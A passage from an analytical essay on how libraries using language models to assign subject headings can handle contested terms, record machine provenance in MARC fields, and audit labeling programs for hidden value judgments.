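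Models' political answers also appear to depend heavily on the setting. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, cite a study in which the framing of the request explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. A cataloging prompt is a very different setting from a chat about abortion or taxes. A good score in the chat is some reassurance that a model won't lecture catalogers, but it is little help in predicting which noun the model will choose.

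### US federal rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the models the US government buys. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

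In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New federal contracts for language models should therefore now include the requirement. Agencies were also told to add it to existing contracts where practicable. A vendor can comply largely by supplying documents, such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy, and does not have to disclose the model's weights.

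The order doesn't list neutral terms, but it names DEI as an example of an ideological dogma. Its supporters can point to an image generator that changed the race of America's founders, a clear factual error probably caused by the developer's attempt at diversity. Critics can fairly reply that a neutrality rule with examples from only one side encourages officials to look for slant on that side. The administration uses "illegal aliens" in its own immigration orders, so an official used to that phrase could sincerely consider "undocumented" partisan. A contractor who wants to keep the contract might not object.

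The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* makes a similar complaint about training, arguing that rewarding Claude for lines such as one about respecting traditional values moves the model toward current US political demands. The training might equally correct an earlier lean the other way. Deciding between these accounts requires some view of where the political middle is, and that differs between the US and other countries.

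The rules have little direct effect on library cataloging. They don't bind the Library of Congress, which is part of the legislative branch. They probably don't cover MEDLINE's indexing program, because the order concerns models that generate natural-language answers and the program only assigns headings. The indirect effect could be larger, since companies sell much the same models to libraries as to federal agencies.

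### Four ways to label the farmworker book

A library that wants to replace the developer's default with a policy of its own has at least four choices. Leaving aside headings for farm work, they would give the book these labels:

| Policy | Labels |
|---|---|
| Use the official heading | *Noncitizens*; *Illegal immigration* |
| Use the term held most neutral | "Unauthorized immigrants" |
| Use the wording of the people described | "Undocumented immigrants" |
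| Use the official heading and report the dispute | *Noncitizens*; *Illegal immigration*; a note that people contest the terms |

Using the official heading keeps the book with others cataloged under the same rules, and anyone who dislikes the heading knows where to propose a change. Robare and colleagues' manual defends this policy, and most working catalogers follow it. Its weakness is that it requires the official heading whatever the wording. A model that followed it in 2015 would have written *Illegal aliens*, and a cataloger who defends the policy has to defend that result too. In this case, the policy also puts the people and the act under separate headings, so no single label identifies the book's subject.

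Both developers seem to want the model to use the term considered most neutral. Respected users of "unauthorized immigrants" include the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organization, and the Library's own catalogers chose "unauthorized" in 2016 for the act of immigrating. The term also describes the farmworkers in a single label. But it isn't an approved heading, so a search for it would find only the books that this library's model had tagged, and somebody would have to decide when another term had become more neutral. That decision can be awkward. When the Associated Press, the news agency, stopped using "illegal" for people in 2013, it also told its writers to avoid "undocumented" and to describe what a person did, as in "entering a country without legal permission". That works well in a news story but is far too long for a tag.

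Using people's own wording gives some control to those the label affects most. The Dartmouth students who wanted *Undocumented immigrants* defended it, as did the American Library Association's council in 2016. The policy works well when a group has a settled name for itself, as many Indigenous nations do. People who crossed a border without permission have no council that could settle a name. Some call themselves undocumented, some just say "immigrant", and some would rather not have a label. A model can't consult them, so it would infer their preference from advocates and journalists, who write far more of its training text. "Undocumented" is also inaccurate for those who have passports.

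Reporting the dispute keeps the shared heading while letting readers know that it isn't the only reasonable choice. In 2013 the librarian Emily Drabinski defended a similar approach, arguing that librarians should teach readers to see the catalog as a biased text because no correction will ever be final. Bowker and Star's argument for keeping categories open to inspection also supports it. But someone has to decide which disputes deserve a note, write the notes and keep them current. If a model adds a warning to every heading that anybody has complained about, readers will learn to ignore the warnings. A note is also a poor remedy for people insulted by a heading, because the heading stays in place.

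For a shared catalog, this last policy seems the best of the four when the official heading is tolerable. The library's headings still match everyone else's, and readers learn something they wouldn't learn from the heading alone. When the heading is a slur or plainly misdescribes the book, a note isn't enough. The publisher in the opening example uses free tags, which have no official form to preserve, so a term that most readers will accept is a reasonable choice, with "undocumented" as a second tag because many people will search for it.

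The developers' documents are compatible with all four policies. A model should follow whichever policy its instructions require, and the documents matter mainly when a library hasn't chosen one.

### Bias, position and acceptability

Calling a term the "most neutral" assumes a standard to measure neutrality against. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that bias is also a deviation from a standard, and that people who call a language model biased often don't name the standard. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias.

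They propose to speak of a model's position instead, meaning the particular place from which its answers seem to come. Developers who call a model neutral imply that its answers come from nowhere. The position builds up in layers: the collected texts, the later training, the standing instructions, the application and finally the conversation. At each layer, the result can differ from what people intended. For example, the makers of one well-known collection of web text tried to filter out harmful pages, but the filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

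Neuman has suggested that language models might write from every standpoint, since they contain representations of so many social identities. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a particular company chose the training texts and particular people rated the answers, so the models still write from a particular standpoint, though its origin is no longer apparent.

Asking where the tag "Undocumented immigrants" came from is therefore more useful to a cataloger than asking whether it is biased, which will probably start an argument about immigration. The source might be the publisher's blurb, a software company's instruction or Anthropic's preference for neutral terms, and in each case somebody could change it.

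Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that "bias" works better for systems that make decisions, because a law or a benchmark can supply an outside standard. Assigning a heading is such a decision. If a library adopts the current LCSH as its standard, "Undocumented immigrants" is an error, and a tester can count how often a model makes it. But the standard can't show whether the LCSH heading is a good choice, which is what the dispute is about. Libraries therefore need the idea of bias to check a model against a rule they have adopted, and the idea of position to argue about the rule itself.

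They also answer two objections. The first is that it may seem wrong to apply the concept to corporate software, because it comes from feminist scholarship, which used it partly to explain why people believe marginalized speakers less than they should. They reply that they are examining the opposite error, people believing models more than they should. The second objection is that a model isn't a speaker and can't answer for what it writes. They reply that the concept can help describe interactions without treating the model as a speaker. That is true, but the objection matters more in a catalog than they allow. Much of the value of knowing a position is being able to hold somebody to it. When a tag has passed through five layers, everyone involved can blame someone else, so the library has to take responsibility for the label, whatever the model's position was.

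Some critics go further and conclude that since no label is neutral, choosing one is simply a matter of whose side to take. This doesn't follow. Imagine that a library asks two groups of readers, one in favor of stricter immigration control and one in favor of looser control, whether each term is fair. These figures are invented:

| Term | Stricter group | Looser group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
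| "Illegal aliens" | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| "Undocumented immigrants" | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| "Unauthorized immigrants" | 65% | 55% | 60% |

The terms have similar averages but differ greatly in who accepts them. The first two are each rejected by most of one group, while a majority of both groups accepts the third. The third still reflects a judgment that permission is the important fact about these people, but far more readers find it acceptable. Training a model to prefer such terms is worthwhile, even if calling them "neutral" is an overstatement.

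Wide acceptance has limits as a test. If people like the farmworkers are 3% of those surveyed, their opinion hardly affects the results. A widely accepted term can also be inaccurate, as "Tulsa race riot" was for decades, so the test works best for choosing among terms that already describe the book correctly. The result also depends on whom the library asks. Readers in Ohio may accept a term that is rejected by readers in Mexico City, for whom the same book is about people who left.

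## Showing readers and catalogers that a choice was made

Suppose a library has chosen a policy on contested terms, and a model applies it to the farmworker book. A reader who finds *Illegal immigration* in the catalog can't tell from the heading that the model picked it, that it comes from LCSH, or that it replaced a heading people had argued over for seven years.

Readers mostly need to know which other terms will find more books. Catalogers deciding whether to copy a record need to know who or what made it, and developers training a model on the catalog need to know which headings came from a machine. A Library of Congress discussion paper on MARC, the standard format for catalog records, notes that people may build datasets from individual fields instead of whole records. A note about the whole record can get lost when someone extracts a heading, so information about a heading's origin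 is most useful when attached to the heading itself.

### The fields of a record

MARC divides a record into numbered fields, and the fields into subfields marked with a letter or digit. Two single-character codes called indicators follow the field number and help a program interpret the content.

Field 040 identifies the institutions that worked on a record. According to OCLC's *Online Cataloging*, part of the WorldCat manual, the library that creates a record puts its symbol in subfield a and the language of cataloging in subfield b. A library that later changes the record adds its symbol in subfield d. A program's choices appear under the same symbol as an employee's. If several libraries have worked on a record, the field also doesn't show which of them added a particular heading.

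Field 650 holds a topical heading, and its second indicator identifies the vocabulary. A 0 means LCSH and a 2 means the Medical Subject Headings. A 7 means that subfield 2 contains another vocabulary's code, such as "homoit" for the Homosaurus, which covers LGBTQ+ terms.

Field 883 is for how a heading came about. The Library of Congress's page *883* (2020) explains that the field began in 2012 as a place to describe machine-generated data and now covers human-made data too. Its first indicator is 0 for fully machine-generated, 1 for partially and 2 for not at all. A library could use these fields for the farmworker book as follows:

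```
040     $a XXX $b eng $c XXX
650  0  $8 1\p $a Illegal immigration $z United States
883 0   $8 1\p $a headingmodel-2.1 $c 0.97 $d 20261201
        $x 20281201 $q XXX $u (address of a page about the process)
```

"XXX" stands for the library's code, and the model's name is invented. The matching "1\p" in subfield 8 links field 883 only to this heading, so a heading that a cataloger adds by hand isn't labeled as machine-generated. Field 883 gives the name of the process, followed by a confidence value between 0 and 1, the date of assignment, an expiry date, the responsible library and the address of a page that describes the process.

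The expiry date could be especially useful for disputed headings, because it would give someone a reason to look at them again. In an example from the documentation, the National Library of Norway set a machine-assigned Dewey number to expire after three years. A program that borrows headings from similar books could also use subfield w, which identifies the record the data came from. A cataloger could then see, for example, that a record made in 1998 was the source of a heading that has since been replaced.

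Field 883 has no subfield for rejected headings or for a warning that a term is disputed. But a library can publish any information it likes at the address in subfield u. If a language model chose the heading, that information should include the prompt. An immigration heading means much less if the model was asked whether the book relates at all to immigration than if it was asked whether immigration takes up a fifth of the book.

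### What libraries mark now

The German National Library has assigned headings by machine since 2014 and handles about 170,000 publications a year this way, according to its *Benchmarking Automatic Indexing Methods on German Scientific Literature* (2025). It keeps these headings in a separate field from those catalogers build by rule, as a table in its *Vorschlagskomponente DNB* (2021) shows. The library also has codes to record whether a person or a machine assigned a heading and which process produced it. Staff check a sample and rate each heading from 0 (wrong) to 3 (very useful).

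The library passes some of this information on to others. *Metadatenprovenienz in Feld ASEQ/MAB 951* (Franke-Maier, 2023), a guide for a German library network, gives the example of *Longitudinal method*, an LCSH heading that the indexing program Averbis assigned in June 2021. The library has since moved to a system built on Annif, which *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Poley et al., 2025) describes. If the older program's headings turn out to share a fault, anyone can use the process code to find them.

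Franke-Maier's guide also shows how easily provenance can get lost. The network's format had no equivalent of field 883, so all the provenance information had to fit into one subfield. The network didn't yet plan for catalogers to edit the machine's headings, so catalogers could see where a bad heading came from but couldn't correct it there.

OCLC treats the mark mainly as a sign that nobody has checked the record. If AI generated a whole WorldCat record, the library gives it encoding level 5, the code for a preliminary record, and adds a note such as "Record generated by AI on May 21, 2024". A library that uses AI to add to an existing record writes a similar note. A cataloger who has reviewed the record with the book in hand may delete the note. OCLC doesn't keep AI-generated metadata out of WorldCat, so it depends on contributors to add these notes.

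This rule suits a cataloger who wants to know whether to trust a record. But reviewers mainly look for mistakes, and *Illegal immigration* isn't a mistake. After the review, nobody can tell whether a machine or a person chose a heading.

Notes that identify machine-made records matter for training data. In the earlier example, a catalog has 10,000 human-made records, 60% of them with label A, and a program adds 5,000 records that all have A. If every machine-made record has a note, a developer can leave those records out and get back to 60%. But if catalogers review 2,000 of them, approve the labels and delete the notes, the developer can exclude only the other 3,000, and the share with A is 67% (8,000 of 12,000). A better rule would keep the note about the machine and add another about the review.

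Ex Libris's *AI Bibliographic Records Enrichment* describes two marks for the records the company's customers share: a note on the record that AI created part of the metadata from the text of the work, and an extra subfield identifying each AI-made field. ULiège Library's *Cataloguing with AI in Alma* (2025) reports that the company had enriched about 245,000 records by June 2025. Alma, the company's cataloging software, also has an AI assistant that suggests metadata for a cataloger to accept or correct. The "AI generated" label in its editor disappears when the cataloger saves the record, according to Harvard's *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT*. Staff can still see that AI was used from usage reports and an icon in title searches, both listed in Ex Libris's *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor*.

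American University Library (2025) uses two fields to label every record that contains AI-generated metadata, even though people review all the AI-generated titles, descriptions and subjects. Its policy also tells readers where to send corrections, which may be the most useful part when a heading is contested.

Common guidance has come more slowly. The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC), a group of libraries that sets shared standards, approved draft principles on AI in March 2025, and its task group submitted a final report that October (PCC project page). According to ALA's *Best of Core Forum* (2026), the principles stress metadata quality and the need for people to guide and review AI output. *Robots in the Catalog* (Oliver and Echols 2026) distinguishes cataloging with AI tools from cataloging works that AI generated. The two are easy to confuse, but a person can catalog a novel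 written by a chatbot without using AI tools. A PCC guide that the Library of Congress lists as updated in May 2026 covers AI-generated works, so it doesn't help catalogers mark headings that AI assigned.

### The Homosaurus laid over LCSH

Provenance fields are mostly useful to staff. A library can show readers that a subject has more than one name by putting headings from several vocabularies on the same record.

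Emory University tried this on its whole catalog of about 4 million records. Tanaka, Michael and Slutskaya (2024), in *Increasing the Discoverability of LGBTQ+ Materials*, describe how a company, Backstage Library Works, used a table that matched existing headings to Homosaurus terms. The process used a fixed table instead of a language model's reading of each book. A record with the LCSH term *Bisexuals* would gain the Homosaurus equivalent:

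```
650  0  $a Bisexuals
650  7  $a Bisexual people $2 homoit
```

A catalog can keep both terms, so a reader can find the book under either name. If the catalog spells out the codes, it can also show which vocabulary each name comes from.

The company had expected to change 15% to 20% of the records but changed only about 5%. It added 559,336 terms, and 79% of them had an exact equivalent in LCSH. Some terms, such as *Bisexuality*, are worded identically in both vocabularies, so adding them to a record that already has the LCSH heading gives readers no new way to find a book.

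Other additions were misleading. The most common was *Gender identity*, which appeared on 53,422 records, about a quarter of those changed. The table added it as a broader term wherever a record had *Men* or *Women*, so a biography of a nineteenth-century woman writer could get it without discussing her gender identity. By the same method, books about non-binary people got *Transgender people*, though not all non-binary people consider themselves transgender. After a trial on 7,804 records, Emory's reviewers had reasonably asked for some broader terms, because *Sexuality* seemed a helpful addition to *Homosexuality*, but adding broader terms as a general rule worked badly.

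The overlay also couldn't supply subjects that earlier catalogers had left out, because its table only gave other names to subjects already on the record. *The Sexual Scene*, a 1973 book, covers homosexuality, abortion and pornography, among other topics. Its only LCSH heading was *Sex customs—United States*, so the overlay added only *Sexual practices*.

Some headings had no safe match. LCSH uses *Sex* for bodies, acts and sexuality, which the Homosaurus treats separately. The reviewers also wanted a person to choose between *Prostitution* and *Sex work*, because the words have different connotations. A language model that reads a description of the book might separate the meanings of *Sex* quite well. But if it chose between *Prostitution* and *Sex work*, it would be making the value judgment the reviewers wanted to leave to a person.

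Clutter is a fair objection to Emory's overlay, but a library could avoid much of it. Of the 656 different terms that the company added, 36% were worded exactly as in LCSH, so readers would lose no search terms if a library left those out. Dropping the automatic broader terms would remove many of the misleading terms.

Some libraries change only what appears on the screen. Tanaka and colleagues give an example from the Triangle Research Libraries Network, whose catalog displays "African American LGBTQ people" where the record has "African American sexual minorities". Readers can still search for the hidden term. They don't see the clutter or the older wording, but they also can't tell that anyone made a choice.

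### Scope notes and warnings

Two names side by side can mislead a reader who doesn't know how people use them. *Mitigating Bias in Metadata* (Hardesty and Nolan 2021) describes a search aid built at Indiana University that let people start from Homosaurus terms and searched the catalog for the matching LCSH terms. One test term was "transgenderism", which the Homosaurus matched to *Gender nonconformity*. The aid made "transgenderism" look like the word that transgender people prefer. It left out the Homosaurus scope note, a short explanation of how to use a term, which describes the word as "pathologizing" and restricts it to historical contexts. Hardesty and Nolan added such notes to the display after the vocabulary's editors pointed out the problem.

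Hardesty and Nolan had also hidden discouraged synonyms and the LCSH terms until a user clicked to see them. A librarian at the university's LGBTQ+ center, who tested the aid, advised that hiding discouraged terms could keep researchers from finding material. Although "gender nonconformity" and "transgenderism" were listed as an "exact match," a subject search for the first returned 267 results and a keyword search for the second returned 289, with different kinds of works in each. Hardesty and Nolan stopped hiding terms.

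LCSH authority records already hold many rejected and earlier names. A catalog could show one in a short line beside the current heading, such as "Earlier heading: *Illegal aliens*", with a link readers could follow to any books still listed under it.

Libraries can often avoid false balance by reporting what happened to a heading. A note on *Armenian genocide* that "some people dispute this term" would give Turkey's denial the same weight as the historical evidence. A note that the Library of Congress used *Armenian massacres* until members of Congress asked for a change would be accurate and more informative.

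A general notice that the catalog contains outdated or offensive language takes less work because a library has to write it only once. It may reassure someone who has just come across a slur. But because it covers every heading, readers have little reason to read it again, and they can't tell from it which headings are in dispute or what else to search for.

### Candidates, flags and abstentions

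A cataloger who sees several possible headings can at least tell that there was a choice. In the tool described in OCLC's *View AI Metadata Enrichment suggestions*, the cataloger gets a list of suggested headings and ticks the ones to insert. Each has a link to a reference record in WorldCat, and another link searches for other works with the same heading. The instructions don't mention reasons for the suggestions or a warning for disputed terms. A program could add both. For the farmworker book, the list might look like this, with invented chapters:

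| Candidate | Support in the book | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| *Illegal immigration—United States* | Chapter 2 follows three families across the border | Critics object to "illegal" |
| *Noncitizens—United States* | Chapters 3 to 9 describe the families' lives in California | Also covers tourists and foreign students |
| No heading proposed | The same chapters | No single approved heading for people without legal status; consider "Undocumented immigrants" as a keyword |

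The last row is an abstention. The model has identified the book's subject but leaves the decision to the cataloger because the vocabulary has no good term for it. A model can also abstain because a two-sentence summary is too vague. The list should show which reason applies, because opening the book will help the cataloger with a vague summary but not with a missing term.

The simplest way to produce flags is to look up each candidate heading in the library's own list of disputed headings, so that a heading gets the same flag on every book. A model can also produce flags without the list. It may flag disputed headings that the list lacks, but it may also flag a heading on one book and not on the next.

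Abstentions take up catalogers' time. If a program processed 170,000 publications a year and abstained on 2% of them, catalogers would have to handle 3,400. At ten minutes each, that is about 14 weeks' work for one person. A library that can't spare the time could add a provisional heading with an expiry date, so that readers can find the publication in the meantime.

Reasons have a more serious weakness, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose the label. A program might copy *Illegal immigration* from similar records and then have a model write a justification from the book's summary. The justification could be sensible and still have played no part in the choice. It is safer to ask for a passage that the cataloger can check. The passage can show that the heading fits the book, but not why the program chose that heading over another. A link to the records it copied would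 be more informative about that choice.

### Why a confidence score misses the dispute

A program trained on past records usually calculates something like the probability that a cataloger would assign a heading. If its scores are well calibrated, about 95% of the headings it scores at 0.95 will match what catalogers chose. Suppose such a program labeled two books in 2015:

| Heading | Similar books with this heading | Confidence | In dispute? |
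|---|---|---|---|
| *Illegal aliens* | 95% | 0.95 | Yes |
| *Nature conservation* | 50% | 0.50 | No |

The program gives *Illegal aliens* a high confidence score because catalogers had no other approved term. It gives *Nature conservation* a low score because many catalogers would have picked *Conservation of natural resources*, which hardly any reader would mind. If the library sends only headings that score below 0.80 to a cataloger, the cataloger will review the harmless choice and never see the disputed one. American University avoids this problem by having people review every subject, and uses confidence scores to decide which of the less important fields to check.

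Real scores can also be hard to interpret. Moedden and Karg (2018) show a German National Library record for a dissertation that the program placed under law with a confidence of 0.99. The same record has *Copyright* at 0.21 and the German heading for the European Union at 0.001. In Franke-Maier's example, *Longitudinal method* had a score of 0.0034. In field 883, a value near 0 means almost no confidence, yet the library supplied the heading anyway, so the program probably used its own scale. *Striking the right balance*, a post on OCLC's research blog Hanging Together, includes unreliable confidence scores among the quality problems librarians raised.

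### Whether disclosure changes what people do

In Bullard's interviews, creators who saw two versions of their record objected to the original more often than those who saw only one, which is some evidence that seeing an alternative matters. But the two groups had written about different subjects, and people judging headings on their own books aren't typical readers.

At Emory, Tanaka and colleagues counted and reviewed the added headings but didn't measure whether readers found more books. At Indiana, Hardesty and Nolan changed their tool after hearing from one librarian and the Homosaurus editors. That feedback is evidence more about good design than about readers' searches.

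Information has to reach someone who can use it. In the case of the canceled humanities grants, the agency's acting chairman could see that some of ChatGPT's reasons were bad, but DOGE rejected his advice. A cataloger who sees a flag but has to accept the program's heading would be in much the same position.

A library whose catalogers are free to choose headings could test flags with a fairly simple experiment. It could show the same suggested headings to two randomly chosen groups of catalogers, with flags for only one group, and count how often each group changes a disputed heading. It should also count changes to undisputed headings and measure the time spent on each book, since a flag that makes catalogers distrust every suggestion would do more harm than good.

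## Testing a classification system for hidden value judgments

Flags only help with disputes that somebody already knows about. To find value judgments nobody has noticed, a library can test its labeling program by changing one thing at a time and counting how often the labels change. Most of these counts don't require a set of correct labels, which is useful because past records are a poor standard for disputed headings. Thelwall, for example, showed without correct scores that at least one of two models was biased for or against some research topics. The topics each model favored also changed when it scored full articles instead of titles and abstracts. This matters for cataloging because programs often get only a summary.

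Suppose a library wants to audit a program that assigns headings to books about immigration. The figures for this audit are invented.

### Changing one feature of a description

The auditor writes 200 short descriptions of memoirs by families who moved to Minnesota and makes two copies of each, one with a family from Norway and the other with a family from Honduras. Neither copy indicates how the family entered the country, so the heading *Illegal immigration* doesn't belong on either. A heading for the family's nationality should change between copies, so the auditor ignores it.

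Let N be the number of pairs, *a* the pairs in which only the Honduran copy gets the heading, and *b* the pairs in which only the Norwegian copy does:

change rate = (a + b) / N

tilt = (a − b) / N

If *a* is 30 and *b* is 4, the heading changes in 17% of pairs, with a tilt of 13 percentage points toward the Honduran families. Some of the changes may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days. The auditor can measure this noise by running identical copies twice. But noise should go in both directions about equally. If each of the 34 changes were a coin toss, 30 or more would go the same way about six times in a million.

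A third copy, in which the family comes from "another country", shows which of the two names made the difference. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of a language model used for peer review, included a similar control. The audit combined two genders, five racial or ethnic groups, four levels of university prestige and ten academic fields, with four invented author names for each combination. The model answered five prompts 50 times for every name, which gave 400,000 responses. For the control, it gave another 2,500 responses to papers with no author named.

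The same method can test whether headings depend on an author's political position. The auditor can write two blurbs that differ only in whether the author wants stricter or looser border control, and check whether only one gets a heading such as *Prejudices*. To test the effect of an author's wording, the auditor can replace "undocumented workers" with "illegal workers" without changing the facts. A program restricted to LCSH should give both versions the same headings, because a controlled vocabulary is supposed to remove differences in wording.

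The largest audit of this type is by Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They put the names of politicians, countries and companies into thousands of sentences that already contained enough information to settle the answer. If a country's funding claims collapse when its partners check them, for example, the right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. For each sentence, they turned the model's label probabilities into a score *s* and compared it with the scores for all the other names in the same sentence:

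δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average score across the names and σ is the standard deviation of those scores, a measure of how widely they spread. Averaged over many sentences, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Politicians from the center and left averaged +0.040, and those from the right and far right −0.052. These differences had the same direction in English, Russian and Chinese and under four kinds of prompt. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones.

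These are good reasons to test a cataloging program for the same thing, but we can't predict its results from them. Elbouanani and colleagues tested 16 models with downloadable weights but none of the best-known commercial ones, and the tasks did not include subject headings. The score also compares each name with the average, so some names have to fall below it, and a negative score doesn't show whether a model rates one country too low or the rest too high.

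An auditor who finds no difference should test another feature before concluding that the system is unbiased. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) found no demographic bias in models instructed to act as a "helpful, respectful, and honest librarian". But it cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which names that implied a group had little effect on models' responses, while dialect had a strong effect. A program could therefore pass the Norway and Honduras test and still mislabel a memoir whose blurb quotes the author speaking in dialect.

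A program can also pass a paired test by treating both groups equally badly. If it leaves discrimination out of every record, changing the family's country will make no difference.

### Changing the vocabulary or the prompt

The same book can get very different subject labels under two vocabularies. *Algorithms in the Stacks* (Walsh, Franklin Rey et al., 2025) compared the Library of Congress headings that Seattle Public Library had for three well-known books with the publishers' BISAC codes, which the book trade uses.

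| Book | Library of Congress headings | BISAC codes |
|---|---|---|
| Alison Bechdel, *Fun Home* | Cartoonists and comics; nothing on sexuality | Include "LGBTQ+" |
| Toni Morrison, *Beloved* | Include slavery and African American women | "Literary"; nothing on race or slavery |
| Salman Rushdie, *The Satanic Verses* | Include surviving an airplane crash; nothing on Islam | "Literary", "Psychological" and fantasy; nothing on Islam |

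Some of these gaps come from how people chose labels rather than from the vocabularies themselves. LCSH has headings for lesbians and for Islam that catalogers could have used. Catalogers chose one set of labels, and publishers, who want to sell books, chose the other.

To isolate the vocabulary, the auditor has to give one model the same books twice, with lists that differ as little as possible. Suppose 100 books are about people without legal status. With current LCSH, the model names the subject fully, using both *Noncitizens* and *Illegal immigration*, on 55 of them. With *Undocumented immigrants* added to the list, it names the subject on 85. If *m* is the number of books on the subject and *c₁* and *c₂* are the numbers whose labels name it under each list, then:

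vocabulary gap = c₂ / m − c₁ / m

The gap is 30 percentage points. The model and prompt did not change, so the difference of 30 books is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the missing heading.

For a prompt test, the auditor keeps the list fixed and varies the instruction. One version might ask for *Illegal immigration* if a book relates to the topic, and another only if the topic fills at least a fifth of the book. On 500 books, the first might produce 140 headings and the second 60, all of them among the 140. The answer has changed for 80 books, and if *d* is that number:

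switch rate = d / N

That gives 16%. The auditor can run the same test by changing the definition, for instance by stating whether it includes people who overstayed a visa, or by reversing the question, as with the humanities grants. The switch rate measures how many of the library's labels depend on a sentence that a software company may have written without much thought. A high rate isn't a fault in itself, since a stricter rule should give fewer headings.

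### Counting missing headings

An omission test requires people to read. They decide which books should have a heading before they see the labels, because a tidy record makes it easy to overlook what isn't there. If *m* books should have the heading and *u* of them lack it:

omission rate = u / m

Suppose readers judge that 80 of the immigration books deal at length with discrimination, and the program left the heading off 32 of them, an omission rate of 40%. The auditor should then measure the same rate for an uncontroversial subject such as farm machinery. If the program also misses 40% of the books on that subject, it is bad at finding subjects in general. If it misses 10%, it handles discrimination noticeably worse.

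Here are the results of the whole audit:

| Test | What the auditor compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, change rate | Norway and Honduras | (30 + 4) / 200 | 17% |
| Paired, tilt | Norway and Honduras | (30 − 4) / 200 | 13 points |
| Vocabulary gap | LCSH with and without one extra heading | 85/100 − 55/100 | 30 points |
| Switch rate | "Relates to" and "at least a fifth" | 80 / 500 | 16% |
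| Omission rate | Readers' judgments and the labels | 32 / 80 | 40% |

Combining these results into a single grade makes little sense because each problem calls for a different remedy. A tilt is a problem with the model, a vocabulary gap needs a proposal to the Library of Congress, and the library can address a high switch rate by settling on one prompt.

Many American libraries already buy audits of their collections' diversity. In a survey of 99 public library workers by Walsh and colleagues, 68% reported that their library had checked how diverse its collection was, often with an automated service from a company that also sells it books. These services classify books mainly by checking their subject headings and the company's own lists, so they are least reliable when a label is missing, which is what an omission test is meant to detect. If *Beloved* has only the label "Literary" and isn't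 on the company's list, the service won't count it as a book about Black Americans. One service counted a journalist's book on the origins of COVID-19 as "Asian Interest", probably because its labels mentioned China.

### Why a random sample isn't enough

Auditors usually check a random sample of records. Suppose a catalog has 100,000 records, 500 of them are on disputed subjects, and 100 of those have bad labels. A random sample of 1,000 will contain, on average, five records on disputed subjects, one of them with a bad label. About 37% of such samples will contain no bad labels (0.999^1000).

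Real headings can be even rarer. Bitter (2024), in *Text Mining Bibliographic Metadata for Inclusivity*, checked all 223,884 book records at Raritan Valley Community College in New Jersey against a published list of problem headings. *Indians of North America* was on 796 records, "prisoners" on 458 and *Juvenile delinquents* on 83. A random sample of 1,000 records would have included about four with the first heading and two with the second, and most such samples would have missed the third.

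Computers can search a whole catalog for a phrase, so counting old wording doesn't require a sample. Counting single words is less reliable. In Bitter's initial list of the 500 most common words in the headings, "juvenile" appeared 4,776 times, but mostly in phrases such as "juvenile fiction". The word counts did reveal an imbalance that a list of bad headings would have missed. "Women" appeared 19,662 times and "men" 2,103 times, partly because LCSH has headings such as *Mentally ill women* with no male equivalent, as if men were the normal case.

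Texas House Bill 4448, introduced in March 2025, would have required schools to submit books to an approved company for an AI review before buying them. The review would determine whether a book was "sexually explicit", which would bar the purchase, or "sexually relevant", which would require a parent's consent before a student could borrow it. Each quarter, the state education agency would audit at least 5% of the submitted materials and drop any company whose system was less than 95% accurate.

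Suppose schools submitted 10,000 books in a quarter, and 100 were health books about puberty. The agency's sample of 500 would include about five of these. If the system wrongly rated every health book as explicit and got everything else right, it would score about 99% and stay on the list. The bill also doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all ratings that are right, and 2% of the books really are explicit or relevant, a system that never flagged anything would score 98%. If accuracy covers only the flagged books, the audit would never count books the system missed.

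Other parts of the bill were better. The bill required a person at the company to verify each result, and the report on a flagged book had to identify the content, its context and the reason for the rating, so an auditor would have had something to check. It also required "bias mitigation protocols" but didn't describe any, and it made a committee of educators, librarians, lawyers and community representatives optional.

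The bill went to committee in April 2025 and died on June 2, according to BillTrack50's *TX HB4448* (2025). The screening went ahead anyway, and *Texas Schools are Using AI to Screen Library Books* (Price, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report that Pearland, near Houston, is one of several districts using AI to keep up with Senate Bill 13.

A stratified sample solves much of the problem. The auditor sorts the records into groups and checks a fixed number from each, so that enough records on rare subjects are checked. For the catalog of 100,000, the first group could be the records with a disputed heading. The second could be records without a disputed heading that have words such as "deported" or "segregated" in the title or summary, since omissions are likely there, and the third would be all the remaining records.

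| Group | Records | Checked | Bad or missing labels found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed heading | 500 | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| Suggestive words, no such heading | 1,500 | 250 | 75 | 450 |
| All others | 98,000 | 500 | 1 | 196 |
| Whole catalog | 100,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 746 |

The auditor has checked 1,000 records, as before, but has found 126 problems. A random sample of that size would have contained about seven. Since the first two groups are overrepresented, each group's rate has to count in proportion to its size:

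estimated share = Σ (N_h / N) × (x_h / n_h)

N_h is the number of records in a group, n_h is the number checked, x_h is the number of problems found, and Σ means the sum over all groups. The estimate is about 0.75% of the catalog. Without the weights, it would be 12.6%.

The rates for the first two groups should be right to within about five percentage points. The rate for the last group is much less certain, because one problem in 500 could mean anything from a handful of bad records to more than 1,000. If the auditor's list of suggestive words is poor, most of the omissions will be in that group, and the audit will barely detect them.

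### Two audits of disputed terms

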